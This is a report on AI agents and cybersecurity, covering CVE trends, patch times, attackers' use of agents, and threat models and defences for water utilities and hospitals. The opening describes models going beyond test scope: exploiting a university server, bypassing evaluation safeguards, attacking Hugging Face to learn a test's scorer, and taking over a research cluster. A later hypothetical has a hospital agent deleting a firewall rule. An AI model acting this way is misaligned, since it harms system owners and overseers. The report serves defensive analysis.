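Good test results also do not guarantee that an agent will stay out of other systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of a set of tests for destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Yet the same model exploited the university's server. Running a calculation on someone else's machine destroys nothing, so these tests did not measure whether the model would do it.

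Developers can also repair the training tasks that teach workarounds. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It fixed the flagged environments before using them again. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Clear limits also help. When researchers reran parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that it was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now advises testers to check that every task has a solution and to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the factual statement is false and gives the agent a reason to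 treat real websites as part of the exercise.

These measures reduce out-of-scope actions but do not eliminate them, so companies also need a way to block the rest. In the company's own tests, Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every case from its October report, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The tests favoured the tools, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic accepts that training alone may not be enough, and has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

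## What public records show about flaws, fixes and attacks

Much of the evidence about agents' skill comes from tests and from companies' announcements about their own products. If agents are already changing security, public records of flaws, fixes and attacks should show it. Lbath and colleagues gathered 503 statements from AI companies, software makers, maintainers, government agencies and researchers about the expected effects of agents on security, and compared them with a decade of these records.

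### The records and what they miss

The survey counts flaws using the CVE Program's list, which by the end of October 2026 held 304,028 records published since 2018. It measures how long fixes take using the Chrome browser's public bug tracker and 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports on to software makers. Its data on attacks comes mainly from a catalogue from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CISA lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence that attackers have used it.

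In the first ten months of 2026, 2,290 CVE records credited an AI system with finding the flaw, up from 268 in 2025, but these were under 3% of the total. Even if people would have missed every one of those flaws, they would explain less than 5% of the year's increase in CVE records. AI's real contribution is almost certainly larger, because most records don't name the tool that found the flaw, but they don't show how much larger.

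CISA's catalogue misses many attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) combined it with a larger catalogue from VulnCheck. Of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers had used about 1,600, and only about a quarter of those were in CISA's catalogue. CISA concentrates on the networks of the US government, so it listed 72% of the exploited flaws in the products of 13 large US firms but only 6% of those in Chinese products. Similarly, Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 flaws that deserved urgent attention that month, of which 31 came from CISA. No catalogue includes attacks that nobody noticed.

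### More flaws, more severe flaws and new finders

Organisations published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

Since 2022, vulnerability records from outside parties such as bug bounty programmes had grown faster than those software makers publish about their own products. That reversed in 2026, when the makers' records rose 2.8 times and the outside parties' rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI so far.

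Mosk has more direct evidence that AI caused part of the rise. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, but Chinese companies could not join because Anthropic's terms barred them from all its models. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese ones over the six months before and after the launch. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, as one would expect if those teams had a much better tool.

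The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the rise was only about 40%, and that estimate was less certain. But this comparison covers just the first two months after the launch, because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The 26 companies could also use stronger public models than the Chinese firms could.

The flaws in the records have also become more severe. The share rated critical or high (a score of at least 7 out of 10) rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. The share also rose among records from the same issuers and for the same types of flaw. The rise began before the surge, with the share going from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 for a fixed set of issuers. Records that credit an AI system have about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers, so there is no sign that AI systems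 find worse flaws than people do.

Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added severity scores only to priority flaws, such as those that attackers are known to use, according to *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026). This could make the flaws that still get scores look more severe as a group. The effect on the survey is probably small, because it uses NIST's score only when neither the issuer nor CISA has provided one.

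Severe flaws at least ten years old appeared in public records 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025, so the old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are part of a wider pattern. Most of this increase reflected the general rise in records, but the share of flaws that were this old also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most flaws in the Linux kernel but for only 2% to 3% of flaws in other software, so the pattern may not hold for all software.

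Many people reporting flaws are new to it. About 43% of the 2026 records name a finder. The records from January to October credit 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to finders with no earlier credit. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Mosk found a similar pattern in the Glasswing firms' products, where flaws found only by researchers without a credit in 2024 quadrupled, while those found by established researchers roughly doubled. Some apparent newcomers may be experienced researchers using a new online name, but this could hardly explain such a sudden reversal. More likely, AI has made it much easier to find a first vulnerability.

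### Whether the supply of flaws will run out

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once agents have searched the code that already exists. Whether they are right depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose an attacker secretly knows about one of a program's severe flaws, chosen at random, and the maintainers fix 80 severe flaws. If the program has 100 of them, there is an 80% chance that the attacker's flaw is fixed. If it has 10,000, the chance is 0.8%. Security researchers call flaws "sparse" in the first case and "plentiful" in the second, terms that Lbath and colleagues trace to Schneier.

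Older evidence is mixed on whether flaws run out. One study cited in the survey found no clear sign of this in mature software, while another found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD declined after years of audits. But Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, so a decline in reports may mean only that the tools in use have found all they can. Other practitioners argue that fixing bugs one at a time will never eliminate them all. Developers also keep adding new flaws as they write new code.

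The 2026 records show no sign that flaws are running out. The monthly count was still rising in October, and old flaws made up a growing share of those with a known age. The number of records crediting an AI system grew 8.8-fold per year between July 2025 and September 2026. The survey also sketches a scenario, based on what happened after fuzzing and audits were introduced, in which these findings peak and then take 10 to 24 months to fall by half.

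### Time to fix and the repair bottleneck

Software makers now have more than twice as many flaws to handle, but the median time from report to fix in the Zero Day Initiative's advisories stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter has the highest quarterly median, 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. At Chrome, the median for outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Chrome fixed flaws in 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system.

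Mosk also found no slowdown in repairs at the Glasswing firms, even though their disclosures had more than doubled. The data on flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to them rule out an increase in repair time of more than about 13%.

But these figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed. Suppose a maintainer receives 10 reports one year and fixes each in 100 days. The next year, 100 reports arrive, and the maintainer again fixes only 10, each in 100 days. The median time to fix is still 100 days, but 90 flaws remain open.

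Lbath and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of reports led to a fix. They grouped the programmes by how their reports reach the owner of the code. OSS-Fuzz is built into the projects' own work. Project Zero, Big Sleep and FuzzingBrain, another AI-based finder, send small numbers of selected reports. The remaining programmes send reports in bulk to outside maintainers. These programmes include syzbot, which automatically fuzzes the Linux kernel, and Patch the Planet, run by the security company Trail of Bits.

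| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the project's work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
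| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, June 2025 | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the selected reports but only 5% to 26% of the bulk ones. This gap existed before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, since syzbot's figures come from 2019 to 2023. AI has since made bulk reporting far more common.

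The groups are not strictly comparable, because the programmes examined different software and their reports differed in severity and accuracy. A false report needs no fix, so a programme that files many of them will have a low share of its reports fixed, even if the maintainers are fast.

Timing also distorts the comparison, because newer reports have had less time to be fixed. Suppose maintainers fix every report after exactly 60 days, and a programme sends 100 reports at the start of each month. After three months, only the first 100 reports, and perhaps the second 100, have been fixed. That is 33% or 67% of the total, although the maintainers will eventually fix everything. Project Zero's figures date from February 2022, when most of its reports were much older than Anthropic's were in November 2026.

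The closest comparison is between two groups of Anthropic's reports. Maintainers fixed 25% of those that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Review probably helped, but Anthropic may also have sent the direct reports later or to busier projects.

Companies that search their own code can have their own engineers fix it. Mozilla, Chrome and Microsoft have all shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. But even large companies may have a growing backlog that the public can't see. Anthropic said that within a month its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms.

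Organisations are also slow to install fixes. Verizon, whose figures the survey cites, reports that they had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

### Whether attackers have become faster

The survey looked at flaws that entered CISA's catalogue no more than 90 days after their CVE record appeared. The median delay has been 2 to 5 days each year since 2022. Each year, CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day the record appeared, with no trend. Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, with a median delay of 5 days, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

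Mandiant's estimates of the average time between a patch and the first known attack seem to contradict this. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before the patch. The figures up to 2022 come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, and the later ones come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

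| Period | Average days from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

Mandiant's average can fall even if attackers get no faster at exploiting flaws that already have patches. Suppose that in one year attackers exploit four N-days, each 20 days after the patch, and one zero-day, 30 days before it. The average is 10 days. The next year they exploit two N-days and three zero-days with the same timing, and the average is −10 days. Something like this happened in 2023, when 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied were zero-days. But Mandiant also found that attackers were getting faster at exploiting N-days.

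The CISA measure hardly reflects such a change, because a zero-day that attackers have used for a month and one they have used for a year can both enter the catalogue on the day the CVE record appears. The median is also already only 2 to 5 days, so it has little room to fall. The steady median is therefore weak evidence that attackers have not sped up.

Mandiant's numbers are equally weak evidence that AI has made attackers faster. Most of the fall, from 63 days to 5, came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. The dates are also uncertain because, as Google Cloud warns, the first attacks on a flaw often go unnoticed or unreported.

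Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses the same catalogue but differs from the survey, reporting that the median time to a CISA listing fell from 8.5 to 5 days and the mean from 61 to 28.5 days. One possible reason is the survey's 90-day limit, which gives flaws from every year the same time to be listed. Without such a limit, recent years tend to look faster because the slowest attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet.

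The number of attacks may be a better guide than their speed. Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, with no upward trend before 2026. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that the monthly average rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. That jump is too large to be ordinary variation if the flaws were unconnected, but a single attack on a phone can use three or more flaws. One month is also too short to establish a trend.

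Mosk found no increase in attacks on the Glasswing firms' products. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of publication. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell by about two thirds, but only because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers did not exploit. The additional flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation. These counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a smaller rise, and they include only flaws published by May.

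### Documented use of agents by attackers

Individual cases show that attackers use agents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. That month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers using malware that relies on AI to change its behaviour while running. But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of Mandiant's investigations, concluded that 2025 was not the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Exploits started 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, and most successful attacks still came from human and organisational failures.

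The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Google also reported its first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this.

In later cases, agents did more of the attack. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes one in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud system, then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords, all in under six hours. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report by the company Gambit Security about agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target.

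On 16 November 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system connected to several language models. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compares popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation without human involvement. Comments in the system's files were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

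*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) overstates the automation, since a person still had to build the system and start it. The server held data stolen from victims, but the published accounts do not show how much of it came from automated exploits, or how often those exploits worked. Many AI-written exploits do not work. After two PHP flaws were patched on 21 October, defenders had to check hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared online and turned out to be useless.

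Other attackers have adopted free AI agents that security testers built for legitimate work. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology and other sectors. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI statement that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack several targets at once. Google's analysts also saw suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with such tools.

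For now these programs are noisy and leave recognisable traces, which makes them easier to catch. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers. An AI company can look for misuse of its own service, but it has no records when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

These reports describe cases but don't estimate what proportion of all attacks those cases represent. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, thinks defenders can assume that all attackers now use AI in some way. That could range from writing a convincing email to running a whole intrusion. No source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to agents.

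### Are defenders keeping pace, or are attackers slow to adopt agents?

Lbath and colleagues give two possible explanations for why the time to fix and the time to attack have barely changed. Defenders may be fixing more flaws, and more severe ones, at their usual speed. Or attackers may not yet be using agents at scale, or not in ways the catalogues record.

The Glasswing results suggest that defenders are keeping pace, at least at large companies with early access to a strong model and engineers to fix what it finds. Many flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed, which suggests that smaller open-source projects are not keeping pace. If attackers were not trying much harder than before, a steady number of attacks is weak evidence that defences are working.

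Slow adoption by attackers would explain why public records don't show faster attacks, even though exploits have been developed quickly in demonstrations. Attackers may have little reason to change their methods while stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws still work. They can also exploit only a limited number of flaws at once, so having more flaws available would not necessarily lead to more attacks.

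The survey's time-to-attack data covers flaws published up to mid-July 2026. The FBI dates the ARTEX attacks to August at the latest, and Google's count of zero-days jumped that month. The data showing a flat trend may therefore stop just before attackers began using agents more widely. Data on flaws published since August will be a better test. If the number of exploited flaws stays level even though attackers use agents much more, defenders are probably keeping pace. If it rises as agents spread, the lack of a rise in early 2026 was due more to attackers being slow to adopt agents than to good defense.

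## How the threat model changes for defenders of critical systems

A water utility can't wait for public records to show how quickly attackers adopt agents. It may run a pump controller for twenty years, so the equipment it buys now will have to withstand attackers in the 2040s. Its threat model should include the assumptions behind its defences. Many organisations never write these down, though their budgets and maintenance schedules depend on them. Agents have made six common assumptions less reliable, but none has become entirely false.

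### Obscurity as protection

Skilled attackers have always been scarce, so they have concentrated on targets worth their time. A small utility with unusual software could expect to be left alone. If a break-in there would earn a criminal $10,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance of success, an attempt is worth $1,000 on average, and a specialist whose week costs $5,000 will look elsewhere. An agent could make such an attempt profitable, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168.

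The Schneier on Security essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, argues that agents don't have to outdo the best human attackers to be useful. They need an advantage in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and scale is enough for obscure targets.

Obscurity still gives some protection, because an agent needs either a copy of the software or a way to reach it, and outsiders can't easily obtain the programs in many industrial machines. Human skill also still matters. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributing the growing risk to AI tools used "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

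A utility can no longer expect attackers to overlook a system that anyone on the internet can reach. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, advises organisations to find out which of their systems are reachable from the internet and to disconnect those that don't need to be online. The agency gives priority to administrators' login pages, legacy systems and the technology that controls physical equipment.

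### The time to install a fix

Organisations have long taken weeks or months to install fixes, which was tolerable while attackers took about as long to build exploits. A simple model shows what happens when exploits arrive sooner. Suppose an organisation updates half of its remaining vulnerable machines every 27 days, at a constant rate. The share still exposed after *t* days is:

(1/2)<sup>*t*/27</sup>

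If an exploit appears on day 63, about 20% of the machines are still exposed. If it appears on day 1, about 97% are.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. In research cited by Lbath and colleagues, automatic updates took 27 days to fix half of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, and manual updates took 41 days. Day 63 is Mandiant's 2018–2019 average for the first known attack. Day 1 is an assumption based on demonstrations in which models built exploits from published fixes within hours.

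| Time to update half of the remaining machines | Exploit on day 63 | Exploit on day 5 | Exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.2% | 61% | 91% |
| 27 days (automatic updates) | 20% | 88% | 97% |
| 41 days (manual updates) | 34% | 92% | 98% |
| 54 days (90% updated after six months) | 45% | 94% | 99% |

*Share of machines still exposed when the exploit appears.*

Faster updates help a lot against an exploit that takes two months to build, but much less against one that takes a day. To get the share of machines exposed on day 1 back down to 20%, the organisation would have to update half of its remaining machines every ten hours. Real organisations also have machines that nobody updates, so the model underestimates how long the last few per cent stay exposed.

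However, attackers never exploit most of the flaws that leave systems exposed, and public records don't clearly show them exploiting the rest any sooner than before. An organisation that can't install every fix at once can therefore still gain a lot by installing the right ones first.

In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to prioritize patches by risk, partly because AI may shorten the time between a fix and an attack. Agencies must rank each flaw by four criteria: whether the affected machine is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If the first three are true and the attacker gains full control, agencies must fix the flaw within three days, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December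 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix, because a fix doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

The directive does not bind utilities or private hospitals, though AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" operators of critical infrastructure to follow it. The directive's ranking also has a weakness against fast attackers, because evidence that a flaw is being exploited arrives only after someone has been attacked, too late to help the first victims.

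### Tedious obstacles and single barriers

Many networks contain obstacles that slow intruders but don't stop them. A common example is the virtual local area network, a setting that separates groups of machines that share the same switches. An intruder who gains control of a switch can change the setting. *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance on isolating vital systems that the Australian Signals Directorate issued in July with CISA, the UK's NCSC and others, calls such controls "minimally effective". The agencies accept them only as a temporary measure until the operator can physically separate the equipment.

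A person might abandon an intrusion after two days of mapping a confusing network. An agent has no such reason to stop, and Hugging Face concluded from the July attack that agents make a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign" cheaper to run. Tedious obstacles still help because each one causes failed attempts that a defender can notice, but they help much less on a network that nobody monitors.

Relying on a single strong barrier, such as a firewall between the office and the pumps, has also become riskier. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance in any year of getting past a given barrier before the utility can repair it, and agents raise this to 30%. With two barriers that fail independently, the risk is 9%, slightly less than it was with one barrier before agents. With three, it is under 3%.

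Defences need to be independent of each other, because two firewalls with the same flaw, or the same administrator's password, can fail together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list less obvious links between office and control networks, including shared servers, storage, backups, login systems and even clocks. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warns that resilience "cannot depend on a single solution or technology". Keeping two networks physically unconnected comes closest to an exception, since no exploit can cross a connection that doesn't exist, but staff can still carry an infected memory stick between them.

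### Attacks without a director or a motive

Defenders often plan around human attackers, who sleep, take weekends off and can work on only a few victims at once. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were busiest on a Saturday and had reached several of its internal clusters by the end of the weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. A small utility that checks its alarms on Monday morning would need a similar change, or a contract with someone to monitor them at night.

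People still build and start most attacking agents, so arrests, sanctions and server seizures remain useful. But these measures are slow, and an agent can finish its attack before anyone identifies its operator.

When defenders build a threat model, they usually also consider who would gain from an attack. This still helps to predict deliberate attacks, since criminals want money and states want secrets or the ability to disrupt a rival. It would not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the agents were trying to learn how a test's scorer worked. Lbath and colleagues note reports of similar events involving models from other companies, including Meta. An organisation can become a target because an agent expects to find something useful there, or just because it shares a name with a fictional company in an exercise.

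The agent may also be the organisation's own, as when OpenAI's agents took over one of its research clusters. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to restore the flow of laboratory results to its wards, and the agent uses an administrator's password to delete a firewall rule that is blocking the connection. The results arrive, but the laboratory's machines are now open to the rest of the network. The hospital's alarms don't go off because no login failed and no exploit ran.

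Most defences are designed to keep outsiders out, but this agent started inside with a valid password. New Zealand's NCSC recommends giving an AI tool its own account with only the permissions it needs, confining it to a sandbox and, ideally, letting it work only on test systems. The advice was written for tools that search code for flaws, but it applies equally to the hospital's agent. If the agent had been allowed only to read the firewall's rules, it would have had to ask someone to change them. These limits also reduce the damage if an attacker takes over the agent.

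### A water utility with old equipment

Suppose a water utility has fifteen-year-old pump controllers whose maker no longer issues fixes. It can update its newer control software only during two planned shutdowns a year, so a flaw in that software may go unpatched for six months. A flaw in the controllers will never be patched, so the exposed share in the patch-window model stays at 100%.

The Five Eyes agencies describe unsupported systems as "strategic liabilities" and single out equipment with long update cycles as a growing risk. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, Whitehouse advises organisations to replace unsupported technology or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it. That could take a utility years and a large part of its budget. Until then, the utility can make its old controllers harder to reach and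 prepare to cut them off completely.

Under the July guidance, the utility would start by listing the smallest set of systems that can deliver water. The list would include the pumps, the chemical dosing and the computers that control them, but not billing. The utility would then ask its most critical customers, such as the local hospital, how much water they need, and set a target for supplying it. Next it would record every connection to the vital systems, including the equipment maker's remote access and the mobile links to distant pumping stations, and build points where staff can disconnect them.

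Some of those links run over a telephone company's network, where the utility can't physically separate its traffic from other customers'. The agencies advise operators to treat such networks as potentially hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device. They warn against relying on the encryption built into the control equipment.

The utility could cut its connections in stages. In the agencies' example, a fictional electricity company starts by blocking remote workers from its control systems. It then blocks remote access from elsewhere on its own premises, cuts the links to its office network, drops its less important links to other operators and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what would trigger each step. It also keeps the plan on paper, because a plan stored on the office network might be inaccessible during an attack.

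The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems at the same time. The utility might disconnect one pumping station successfully, then disconnect all of them and discover that every controller takes the time from a clock on the office network.

The agencies' July guidance asks operators to plan to run in isolation for an extended period but sets no minimum length. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), an earlier version for Australian operators, set a target of three months. CISA's initiative, announced in May, asks operators to assume that telephone, internet and suppliers may be unreliable and that attackers may already be inside. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that the initiative isn't binding, but the law firm expects it to matter in lawsuits and insurance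 disputes after an attack. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) passed the July guidance on to water utilities.

The July guidance addresses threats from states and criminals and does not mention AI. However, the Australian Signals Directorate's announcement of the guidance, *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, names advanced AI as one reason the threat is growing. Isolation suits that threat well because defenders don't need to know who the attacker is, what they want or which flaw they have found.

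But isolated systems miss security updates and outside monitoring, and staff have to move data on memory sticks, which can carry malicious programs. A utility that has been isolated for three months may therefore be more vulnerable when it reconnects than it was before it disconnected. It also needs enough people to run pumps by hand while it is isolated.

### A hospital that has to stay connected

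A hospital is less able to disconnect because it exchanges records with other hospitals, receives calls from ambulances and may depend on laboratories or software elsewhere. The agencies recommend that operators in this position strengthen the boundary around vital systems and be able to rebuild those systems quickly. They also suggest specialised gateways that let only certain data pass between networks.

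If the hospital has an old scanner it can't update, it could put the scanner on a separate network from which it can send images to the archive but can't reach anything else. An attacker who took over a receptionist's computer would then have to get past the gateway between the networks before they could attack the scanner. The hospital should also keep a clean copy of the scanner's software and know how long it takes to reinstall. If reinstalling takes two days, the hospital needs a plan for working without scans during that time.

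New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in. Besides trying to prevent every intrusion, a hospital therefore has to make sure that one infected computer can't stop an operation.

### How quickly the ability spreads

A utility can't count on models good enough to attack it staying limited to a few AI companies' customers, because anyone can download a comparable model soon afterward. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in August 2026, four months after selected partners received Claude Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for browser-engine flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

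In separate work by Epoch AI, also cited in the survey, GLM-5.3 developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. Defenders therefore now have less time to patch even against attackers without access to restricted models.

Other estimates of the delay range from about 4 to 10 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, put GLM-5.3 about 4 months behind the best American models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two earlier open-weight models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Lbath and colleagues estimate a lag of about 8 months across twelve security benchmarks, with a range of 5.4 to 10.

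The lag also depends on the model and the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive tasks. In AISI's own study, the lag was longer in simulated networks than in short tasks, so a model that can build an exploit may still fail to carry out a long attack. AISI considers its evidence from the networks weaker, however.

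Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or ban users. Anyone can also remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights after only two weeks of safety evaluation.

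### Restricted access and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. According to Cheng and colleagues, one of the main reasons for the restriction was the model's ability to build complete exploits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

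Early access to a restricted model may protect defenders if a comparable open-weight model follows eight months later, but not if it follows after four. Suppose a software maker gets a restricted model on 1 April, uses it to find a flaw, and releases a fix on 1 July. A hospital installs the fix on 1 November. If the open-weight model comes out on 1 August, attackers have three months to use it against the hospital. If it comes out on 1 December, the hospital will have fixed the flaw a month earlier.

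Critics think the restriction hurts defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objects that defenders lost access to the best model just as attackers gained one nearly as good that nobody can monitor. Saxe also expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords. Uren's title, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), makes a similar point about the whole policy.

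The case for giving defenders a model early is stronger than the case for keeping it from attackers. Mosk's comparison suggests that early access helped the partners find many more flaws in their own products. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether restrictions reduce misuse, and they expect restrictions to delay the spread of these abilities by only months.

Anthropic has since widened access, introducing three levels in October 2026 for verified security professionals, with fewer blocked requests. Most utilities will still benefit mainly through their suppliers, and only after they install the suppliers' fixes. When a supplier finds more vulnerabilities in its software, utilities therefore have more updates to install.

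### Defences ranked by their evidence

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences. They call the evidence strong if a defence improved security in large-scale use and the result has been confirmed by more than a vendor's own report. Evidence is moderate if someone other than a vendor measured any useful effect on real software, and weak otherwise. Some of their results bear directly on critical systems:

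| Defence | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Smaller attack surface | Moderate | Removing unneeded parts of an operating system's kernel cut the attack surface by 50–85% |
| Compartments | Moderate | After Chrome separated websites from each other, reports of one kind of flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
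| Automatic updates | Moderate | Half of vulnerable computers fixed in 27 days, against 41 with manual updates |
| AI-assisted detection and response | Weak | One vendor reported 80% precision over 120 days |
| Isolating systems that can't be updated | Weak | Official advice, with no measured outcome |
| Restricting access to models | Weak | No measured effect on misuse |

Memory-safe languages are the strongest of these defenses because they remove a whole class of flaws, however skilled the attacker is. On Android, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 20% of vulnerabilities, but that share could also have fallen because other flaws became more common. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, the number of memory-safety flaws fell by about 92%. The benefit also depends on the software, and most of curl's recent vulnerabilities were not memory-safety flaws.

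A utility can't rewrite the software in its pump controllers, but it can ask for a memory-safe language when it buys the next ones. It can reduce its attack surface sooner, for example by removing remote-access programs that nobody uses. Dividing its systems into compartments limits what an attacker gains from any flaw that remains.

Isolation has a weak evidence grade, even though governments recommend it for exactly these systems. The grade is weak because of a lack of measurement, and trials that leave some utilities exposed for comparison would be hard to justify. A utility still has good reason to isolate an unsupported controller, because isolation makes the controller harder for attackers to reach. A weak grade is more worrying for a complicated product whose maker claims that its AI will stop attacks.

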